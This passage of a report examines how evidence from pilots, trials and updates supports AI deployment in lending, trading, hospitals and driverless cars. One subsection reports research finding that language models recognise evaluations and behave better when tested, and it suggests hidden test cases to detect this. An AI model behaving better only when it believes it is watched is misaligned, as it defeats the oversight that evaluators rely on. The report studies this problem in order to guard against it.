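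Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they reject, so they often assume these people would have repaid like approved applicants with similar scores. This is called reject inference. The assumption is wrong if the lender turned people down for a good reason that isn't in the data, such as something a loan officer noticed in an interview. To get direct evidence, the lender has to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally reject. Estimating a default rate of around 15% to within three percentage points takes about 550 loans. If each default costs £3,000, the lender loses roughly £250,000, less the interest that the other borrowers pay.

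Defaults also harm borrowers, who can be left with debts and a damaged credit record. A bank should therefore leave people who clearly can't afford the loan out of the test. The bank will then have no evidence about them, but this does little harm if the new model isn't allowed to approve them either.

### Few crises

Even complete records cover few crises. If severe recessions arrive at random about once every 15 years, a bank's 15-year record has a 37% chance of containing none. Each recession is also closer to one independent test than to thousands, however many borrowers it affects. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one crisis in ten, a bank would need 29 crises without a failure, which would take about 435 years at that rate.

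Banks use stress tests, which feed the model an imagined crisis, such as a doubling of unemployment and a 30% fall in house prices. These tests can expose a model that would clearly break down in such a crisis. But their results are only as reliable as the test designers' guess about how everything else would change if unemployment doubled.

### When many firms use the same model

Suppose a trading model sells whenever prices drop by 3%, and a firm that accounts for 0.5% of daily trading tests it for a year. The firm's sales hardly affect the price, and the trial goes well. If 40 such firms adopt the model, together accounting for a fifth of daily trading, they will all try to sell at the same moment. Prices will drop further, which may trigger the rule again. Each firm's trial could have been accurate without revealing this, because the other 39 weren't using the model at the time. Trials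 of driverless cars can miss similar problems, which the next section covers.

Sharing a model can also hurt borrowers. Imagine three lenders whose models each wrongly reject 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject only 1 in 8,000 of these people. If the lenders buy the same model and data, all three reject 1 in 20. A trial at one lender would show a 5% error rate in both cases.

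According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), a survey by two British regulators found that 86% of financial firms use AI. That figure covers many unrelated uses, so it doesn't show how many firms depend on the same model for the same decision. A firm can list its own suppliers, but only a regulator or a large supplier can see how much of the market relies on any one supplier.

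FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports a warning from US Senator Ruben Gallego that AI agents looking out for risk could start a run on banks if they can move money. A bank could not rule this out by testing its own agents, because the danger comes from thousands of depositors' agents reacting to the same news.

### The eighth server at Knight Capital

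Staging can also fail for much simpler reasons. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of SMARS, the software that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

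Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was opening that day. It began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg, which sent orders to the market without stopping.

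In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short another $3.15 billion, and eventually lost over $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule on brokers' access to the market.

Knight's staging limited how many servers changed each day, but not how much money the firm could lose. It also produced almost no evidence, because the new code couldn't process the orders it was written for until the exchange's programme opened on 1 August, when all the servers started receiving them. A useful first stage would have sent a few live orders to one server at a time and compared the orders each server sent out with the orders it received.

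The other safeguards failed as well. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop the orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those too.

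Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. That loss was a warning sign, but Knight fixed only the immediate problem and didn't ask whether other systems could also send bad orders.

Much of this applies to any software rollout, including AI. A firm should confirm that every machine is running the version it tested, rehearse going back to the old version, and put loss limits outside the system they restrain. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

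But the Knight case doesn't show how AI models behave. SMARS followed fixed rules, and engineers could find the fault that made Power Peg fail by reading the code. If all eight servers had held the right files, the new code would have worked. A learned trading model can be correctly installed on every server and still make bad trades in a kind of market that its training data didn't include, and checking the files wouldn't reveal the problem. A firm using such a model needs the checks that Knight lacked and separate evidence about the model's decisions.

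### Live testing in Britain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, has set up a programme called AI Live Testing for the stage between development and wide use. The FCA proposed it in April 2025 and received 67 responses (FCA, *AI Live Testing*, 2025). A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* reports that respondents broadly supported the idea, but some worried about data quality and about how little firms can see of models they buy from others.

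The programme is voluntary. Firms compete for places and need a working proof of concept. Existing rules still apply, and the FCA (2025) said it would rely on them and avoid extra regulations for AI. Advai, a British AI-testing company, provides technical support.

The FCA planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each. *FCA to assess good and bad use of AI* (Tuahene, 2026) lists NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl in the first. The second has eight members, including Barclays, UBS, Experian and Lloyds' pensions business Scottish Widows. According to the FCA (2026), the second cohort began testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year, and the regulator will publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

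The results so far are therefore descriptive. The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the live tests, ordinary supervision and discussions with firms. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to raise risks when they emerged. Some had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. Others assumed that customers would understand what an AI tool wrote. By contrast, one firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints first tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer.

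In this report's terms, the first two failings are missing gates, and the firm that tested its wording ran a small but proper stage. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. Case studies can show a firm what to avoid, but not how often AI tools harm customers or whether firms in the programme do better than others. The second question may be hard to answer even with the full evaluation, because firms that volunteer to test under a regulator's supervision are probably more careful than average.

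According to The Paypers, the FCA also expects firms to report near misses as well as serious AI failures, and says AI agents need "continuous, conditional assurance". Such assurance resembles the permission discussed earlier for growing fleets, which lapses unless new evidence supports it.

### American guidance and its exception

A guidance letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US document on bank models from 2011 until 2026. On 17 April 2026, three bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced it with SR 26-2.

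The new guidance describes a sequence much like the one at the start of this section. Developers test the model, then it is challenged by other experts who have enough independence and standing to force changes. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank that urgently needs the model sooner can limit how it uses the model or monitor it more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happened, including through backtests, and considers further analysis before extending it to a new purpose. The bank also checks whether several of its models rely on the same data or assumptions and could fail together. This check covers only models within one bank, so it doesn't solve the problem of many banks sharing the same model.

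The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no pass marks, and regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though the Federal Reserve notes that they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. This flexibility makes sense for a document that covers everything from mortgage pricing to fraud alerts, but it also allows a bank to follow the guidance and still choose a weak test.

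The largest gap is in a footnote that excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A learned credit-scoring model is covered, but a chatbot built on a language model or an agent that makes payments is not. Banks must rely on their general risk management for those systems, although they have less experience with them than with credit scores. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

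The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers what an AI system may do, who can approve or suspend its actions, whether the bank can reconstruct what the system did, and how to reverse harmful actions. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative levels of risk, with higher levels potentially calling for stricter testing and less autonomy. Under this approach, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. What a system can do is a better basis for deciding how much evidence to demand than how sophisticated its model is. But the framework imposes no new requirements either.

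American regulators have begun asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they would shut the agents down, according to unnamed sources cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The FDIC has asked the public how its examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption, FedScoop reports. Examiners could reasonably start by asking for the pilot's loss limit, its pass marks and the date the bank wrote them down.

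## Does the evidence hold in new places, at larger scale and with less supervision?

A reliability claim holds only under its stated conditions of use, and moving to the next stage usually changes those conditions. The next hospital may treat older patients, a car may lose its safety driver, or a fleet may grow from ten cars to a thousand. Some systems may also behave differently once nobody is testing them. Evidence from the earlier stage supports the new use only if there is good reason to think these changes don't affect reliability.

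### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays. The researchers measured the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

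With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An alarm could add most when doctors had not promptly given antibiotics to a patient with sepsis. The model identified 183 such patients, about one for every 38 it flagged.

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured accuracy differently, so the drop from Epic's figures doesn't show that the model performed worse at a new site. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the university's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored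 scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A model whose score rises when a doctor orders antibiotics can look accurate by Epic's method, even though the score gives that doctor no new information.

The hospital also mattered. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

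### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. The new version did better at every site than the old one, which ran silently on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly matching Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

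| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis | Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | Share of sepsis that starts in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The right alarm threshold varied widely between hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A higher AUC also didn't guarantee more useful alarms. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but sepsis was less than a third as common there as in Oregon, so a larger share of its alarms were false.

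Some differences had little to do with the patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had already met the criteria by the end of that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. This share depends partly on how fast a hospital draws and tests blood, which Epic can't determine from another hospital's records.

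Doctors could see the new model's alarms during this study, which may have inflated its measured accuracy. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompted a doctor to order them could be more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably at the four sites, which makes a large effect less likely, but a silent trial, in which doctors can't see the alarms, avoids the problem.

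Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report such a trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. Over 198,494 encounters, the locally trained model had an AUC of 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. Using only scores from before an order for cultures or antibiotics did not change the AUC.

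The way researchers count predictions can change the result even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) silently ran the standard version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals in the Tufts system near Boston. Counting one score per hospital stay, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for each true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as a nurse on the ward would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alarms rose to 24 for each true one. The hourly result depends on choices such as how far ahead an alarm must predict sepsis, and retraining the model might have improved it. Still, a hospital needs the hourly count to decide how many alarms its nurses can handle.

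### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where a car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25 mph. Freeways also have hazards that are rare on city streets. In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times, according to the report Waymo submitted to NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

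On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. They had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Fox Business reports in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* that the pause affected several cities. In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

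The Arizona Daily Star found no incidents involving Waymos and freeway construction in the federal data for Phoenix, so there was little warning in the crash record. Waymo acted on a leading indicator before the fault appeared in injury figures, as a good halt trigger should allow. But its first response, after Phoenix, didn't prevent similar failures in the Bay Area a month later.

In January, California's Public Utilities Commission had asked whether companies should file a new attestation when they expand service in ways that affect passenger safety plans, such as by adding freeways. The existing attestation is meant to ensure that a fleet has road experience before it carries passengers. Waymo (2026) replied that companies already operating had this experience and shouldn't need a new attestation for each expansion. The construction zones are a counterexample, because more than 100 million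 driverless miles had not shown that the cars would stay out of closed freeway lanes. However, a month of ordinary freeway driving might not have revealed the fault either, if the cars met few construction zones.

### When the supervisor leaves or stops looking

As with Tesla's monitored robotaxis, results from a supervised stage depend on both the system and its supervisor. Suppose a dosing program recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 times, and a pharmacist catches 95% of these errors. Patients then receive one dangerous dose for every 20,000 recommendations. If the hospital stops the pharmacist's checks, patients receive 20 times as many dangerous doses. If the pharmacist keeps checking but gets used to agreeing and catches only 80% of the errors, patients receive four times as many, even though the program hasn't changed.

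The pharmacist may become less careful because the program has improved. Someone who finds an error every day has more reason to keep looking than someone who finds one a month. If an update cuts the program's errors to a quarter, but the share the pharmacist catches drops from 95% to 80%, as many errors reach patients as before.

An experiment with doctors in Pakistan shows how strongly people can rely on AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73% on their diagnoses, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points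 (95% confidence interval 7 to 21).

All the physicians had taken a course on using AI, so training alone didn't protect them from flawed advice. But the experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. Written cases also leave out the patient, who might say something that makes a doctor reconsider. The result is good evidence that a doctor's approval is not an independent check on the advice, but it doesn't give an error rate for any hospital.

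Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need when it is unavailable. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that its staff would perform as well during an AI outage as they did before the hospital introduced AI.

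A hospital can measure how often its pharmacists catch the program's errors by planting errors among the recommendations, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. Out of 50 planted errors, a pharmacist who catches 95% would miss two or three on average, and one who catches 80% would miss ten. The hospital should repeat the test months later, when the novelty has worn off. It should also record the program's recommendations before anyone corrects them, because they are the best evidence from a supervised stage of what would happen without supervision.

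### San Francisco's power cut

Remote workers can still help Waymo's driverless cars when the software can't confidently choose what to do. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company told San Francisco officials it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. That is enough operators if only a few cars need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to the company's filing with the state commission, these requests caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., they began to rise far above their normal level, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo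 suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point, and the company recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The "more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis" in some news and official accounts are apparently these stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

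The stops still had serious consequences. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

This failure could happen only with many cars on the road at once. In an invented example, remote workers can answer 60 requests a minute, and each car in a blackout needs help after every two minutes of driving. A fleet of 100 cars sends at most 50 requests a minute, so nobody waits long. With 800 cars, the workers can keep only about 120 moving (60 requests a minute × 2 minutes), and the other 680 wait about 11 minutes each. A pilot of 100 cars could go through many blackouts without revealing this problem.

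Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. So a safeguard that was sensible for a small fleet contributed to the failure of a large one. Philip Koopman told reporters that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). The cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, freeing one robotaxi could require moving another first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

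Like the trading firms that all sell at the same moment, the cars share a resource, in this case the remote workers. Driving more miles with a small fleet doesn't test whether those workers could handle a larger one. Before expanding, Waymo could run a load test that simulates an outage with the planned number of cars, sends the resulting requests to its real staff, and measures how long each car waits. It could repeat the test with the phone network failing or half the staff absent.

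Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they don't show how the fleet would cope with an earthquake, which could block roads and knock out communications as well as traffic lights.

### Products that recognise a test

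A test record can also fail to carry over to ordinary use because a product behaves better under test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests, using signals such as steering wheel position and speed, and then turn on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have produced more misleading results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while the cars were on the road.

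Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but general-purpose language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, tracked how often a model's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being evaluated. In one experimental training run, the figure rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to take the hidden, forbidden actions that the tests were designed to detect. Good test results could therefore overstate how well such a model behaves in ordinary use.

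The problem has since limited what testers can conclude. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo found high levels of evaluation awareness in an early version of the model. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Written reasoning is also an imperfect measure, because a model might recognise a test without saying so, or say so and still behave as it otherwise would.

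It isn't known how much this matters for products in hospitals, cars and banks. An X-ray classifier turns an image into a score, and there is no obvious reason it would perform better during a test, although accidental differences, such as which scanner produced the test images, could affect its scores. Products built on language models are a more serious concern. But the findings come mainly from tests of whether a model will deceive people or break rules, and they don't show that a model gives better medical advice when a prompt looks like a test.

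A silent trial offers some protection because its inputs are real, but it offers less for an agent that takes actions, since the agent may notice that its orders have no effect. A bank could mix unlabelled test cases into an agent's live work, block the resulting payments, and compare the agent's error rate on these cases with its error rate in an announced test. If the agent makes errors in 1% of announced cases and 3% of hidden ones, the bank would need about 770 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

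### Evidence that carries over

Results for separate groups of patients carry over better than a single average. At Tufts, among people without sepsis, Epic's model falsely flagged about 1% of those under 34, 9% of those aged 34 to 69 and 32% of those over 69. The overall rate was 12%. Now suppose another hospital's patients are 10% young, 40% middle-aged and 50% over 69. If the rates for each age group stay the same, its overall false-alarm rate will be

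0.1 × 1% + 0.4 × 9% + 0.5 × 32% ≈ 20%

The hospital can then check this prediction in a silent trial. If the result is about 20%, the age of its patients probably explains the difference from Tufts. If the result is 30%, something else has changed, such as how nurses record vital signs, and the hospital should find out what before turning on the alarms.

Such a trial can be short. To measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases. Tufts had 1,049 in 11 weeks, so it could have collected 370 in about four weeks. But only 77 of the 1,049 cases were in Black patients, and measuring the model's sensitivity for them with the same precision would take about a year. A trial can also produce too little data to support a conclusion, as in the IIHS study, which had only two Waymo crashes in Austin.

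When the new conditions include something rare, testers should look for it directly. Suppose a car on the freeway meets a construction zone once every 500 miles. To support a claim that the car wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 100 zones, a company would need 299 zones without an error, or about 150,000 miles of ordinary driving. It could reach 299 zones much sooner by sending cars with safety drivers to planned roadworks, and it should vary the signs, cones and lighting so that the zones aren't all alike.

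Until those results are available, software can keep the system within the conditions already tested. Xu and colleagues suggest that the CT component in their osteoporosis design reject a scan if the scanner's settings are outside the range validated by the component's developers.

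## Does a software update cancel the evidence?

Developers usually keep changing a system's software, even when its location, scale and supervision stay the same. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that any update can weaken predictions based on past driving data. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, so applying it strictly means treating each version as a new system with no record.

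According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard IEC 61508 also accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, but they concede that it is hard to say how much to discount the old record. Some guidelines accept evidence from before a change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, notes that these guidelines don't specify how much weight to give it, which can lead to overoptimistic claims.

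The time needed to gather new evidence after an update depends on the claim being tested and how many miles the fleet drives. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 3.9 million a week. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover 420,000 miles a week. The table shows how long it would take to establish, with 95% confidence, that a new version with no record has fewer crashes than human drivers on comparable roads.

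| Type of crash | Miles needed | Waymo's fleet | 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.7 million, with at most two such crashes | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | 14 million, with none | 4 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Death | 136 million, with none | 35 weeks | 6 years |

Suppose each company updates its software every six weeks. Waymo could test every version against the first two claims before replacing it, but could never finish the test for deaths. After six weeks without a fatal crash, the upper bound on the rate would still be about six times the human rate. The smaller fleet could finish only the first test. So if no evidence carries over between versions, a company with a large fleet can quickly gather new evidence about injuries, but will never have enough about deaths.

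### What the old version's miles are worth

Zhao and colleagues (2020) extend conservative Bayesian inference, the cautious method described earlier, to an update from an old version A to a new version B. The assessor has confidence θ that A meets a strict target, ε, and confidence φ that B is no worse than A. The same mathematics applies to a car that moves from city A to city B.

The claim is that B's death rate is at or below a limit, p. The least favourable prior has three possibilities:

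- Both versions only just meet the target (probability φ + θ − 1).
- Both are slightly worse than the limit (probability 1 − θ).
- A is almost perfect, but B is slightly worse than the limit (probability 1 − φ).

If A drives nA miles and B drives nB miles without a death, the odds that B satisfies the claim are at least about

(φ + θ − 1) × e^(−ε(nA + nB)) ÷ [(1 − θ) × e^(−p(nA + nB)) + (1 − φ) × e^(−p × nB)]

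A's clean miles make the second possibility less likely, but only B's own miles can count against the third.

In the earlier example, with θ = 0.9 and ε at a hundredth of the human death rate, A needed 69 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that it was as safe as a human driver. The next table shows how many such miles B then needs for the same claim.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A (φ) | Miles B needs | Miles B would need if A had never driven |
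|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 69 million |
| 0.99 | 19 million | 79 million |
| 0.95 | 73 million | 112 million |
| 0.9 | 117 million | 144 million |
| 0.8 | 177 million | 194 million |

(Zhao and colleagues put the figure for φ = 0.8 at around 170 million.) If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, the two versions' miles can be added together. A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the testing B needs. With a 20% doubt, A's 69 million miles reduce B's required testing by only 17 million, and B needs more than twice as much testing as A did, although it is probably at least as safe. The assessor had direct reasons to think that A met its target, but judges B only by comparison with A. If those reasons also apply to B, it may be better to assess B directly.

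A longer record for A can increase the number of miles B needs. With φ = 0.8, the formula requires at least about 161 million miles from B, a minimum it reaches when A has driven about 360 million. If A had driven 10 billion miles without a death, B would need 258 million, more than if A had never driven. This is because such a long record suggests that A is almost perfect, and in the least favourable prior A is that good only when B is not.

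### Improvement regardless of the starting point

Evidence that the old version of a system is good can, surprisingly, count against the new version. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace this effect to what the assessor means by calling the new version "no worse". The assessor may know only that systems built by the new method are usually better than systems built by the old one. If the old version then turns out to be exceptionally good, the new version may well not match it.

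In other cases, the assessor can argue that B is probably at least as good as A *whatever* A's true failure rate is. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this "unconditional improvement". It could apply if engineers fix a known fault and change nothing else, or if they add an independent monitor that can trigger a safe stop. Some doubt remains because fixes occasionally introduce new faults, and the assessor can base φ on how often similar changes have done so.

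Under this condition, the odd effect disappears. As A's clean record grows without limit, the odds that B satisfies the claim approach at least

φ/(1 − φ) × e^(nB(p − ε))

This is the earlier formula for a single version, with φ in place of θ. In the limit, the assessor's initial confidence in A no longer matters. If the assessor is 95% sure of the improvement, B needs no miles of its own for a 95% claim. If the assessor is 90% sure, B needs 69 million miles for the same claim. The old record can therefore raise confidence in an untested B to φ at most. The theorem covers only very long records for A. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) studied systems that might be fault-free and also found that the old record can help substantially, especially while the new version has little experience.

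A retrained driving network will seldom qualify. Suppose the old network causes 100 dangerous situations per million miles and a safety monitor resolves 99 of them, leaving one crash. The new network causes only 50, but they are of unfamiliar kinds and the monitor resolves 48, leaving two crashes. The car is now more dangerous, even though the network has improved. Many updates are also meant to make the ride smoother or the trip faster rather than to improve safety.

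Assessors can also be too optimistic when they are certain that the new version is better. *On reliability assessment when a software based system is replaced* (2019) shows that this happens when they use their beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one, even though doing so seems cautious. Suppose the old program had a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of failing once in 10 uses. After 50 clean tests of the new version, an assessor using that prior would put the chance of failure on the next use at 0.05%. But if the developers' work only turned a program that fails once in 10 uses into one that fails once in 100, the improved program would often pass 50 tests. The correct figure would then be 0.38%, over seven times higher.

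### Forecasts from takeovers

Reliability growth models use a system's history of improvement as evidence. They assume that each failure reveals a fault, which engineers then try to fix, so the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. Analysts fit a model of this trend to the past gaps and use it to predict the next one. The models differ in assumptions such as how much each fault contributes to the failure rate.

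Zhao and colleagues applied eight of these models to 51 months of Waymo takeovers and compared each forecast with the gap that followed. Each forecast implies a length that the next gap has a 10% chance of falling below. If the model is well calibrated, about one gap in ten will be that short. If three in ten are, the model is too optimistic, and researchers can use the discrepancy to correct its next forecast. This recalibration brought the models closer together. Such checks may be uncommon. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) wrote that he had read many papers on these models and found none that compared the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. Zhao and colleagues did make this kind of comparison, but Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so they had to place the takeovers at random within each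 month.

Even an accurate forecast predicts only takeovers, which are a poor measure of safety. A takeover happens when the car detects a problem and hands over control, or when the driver decides to intervene. Drivers may intervene because they are nervous about an unfamiliar junction or because the ride is uncomfortable. The count also misses dangers that neither the car nor the driver notices, when luck prevents a crash.

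The number of takeovers can therefore fall even as the car becomes more dangerous. Suppose one version has 100 takeovers over a given distance, two of which prevented a crash. The next version has 50 over the same distance, four of which prevented a crash. Takeovers have halved, but without a driver to intervene, the car would crash twice as often. If regulators or investors judge a company by its takeover count, it also has a reason to discourage drivers from intervening.

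Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest that a forecast could help set the prior for a new version if analysts first removed irrelevant takeovers and added dangers that drivers missed. But the forecast would also have to be accurate at very high confidence levels, such as 99%, which researchers have rarely checked.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have to decide which changes need a new review. In the United States, a company normally needs one if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can instead approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes three parts:

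- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model on images from more types of scanner. It should explain whether each change will be automatic and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

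The company may then make the listed changes without a new review if the new version passes the tests in the plan. The device must keep its intended use, so a program approved to find bleeding in the brain couldn't be changed to find tumours this way. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020.

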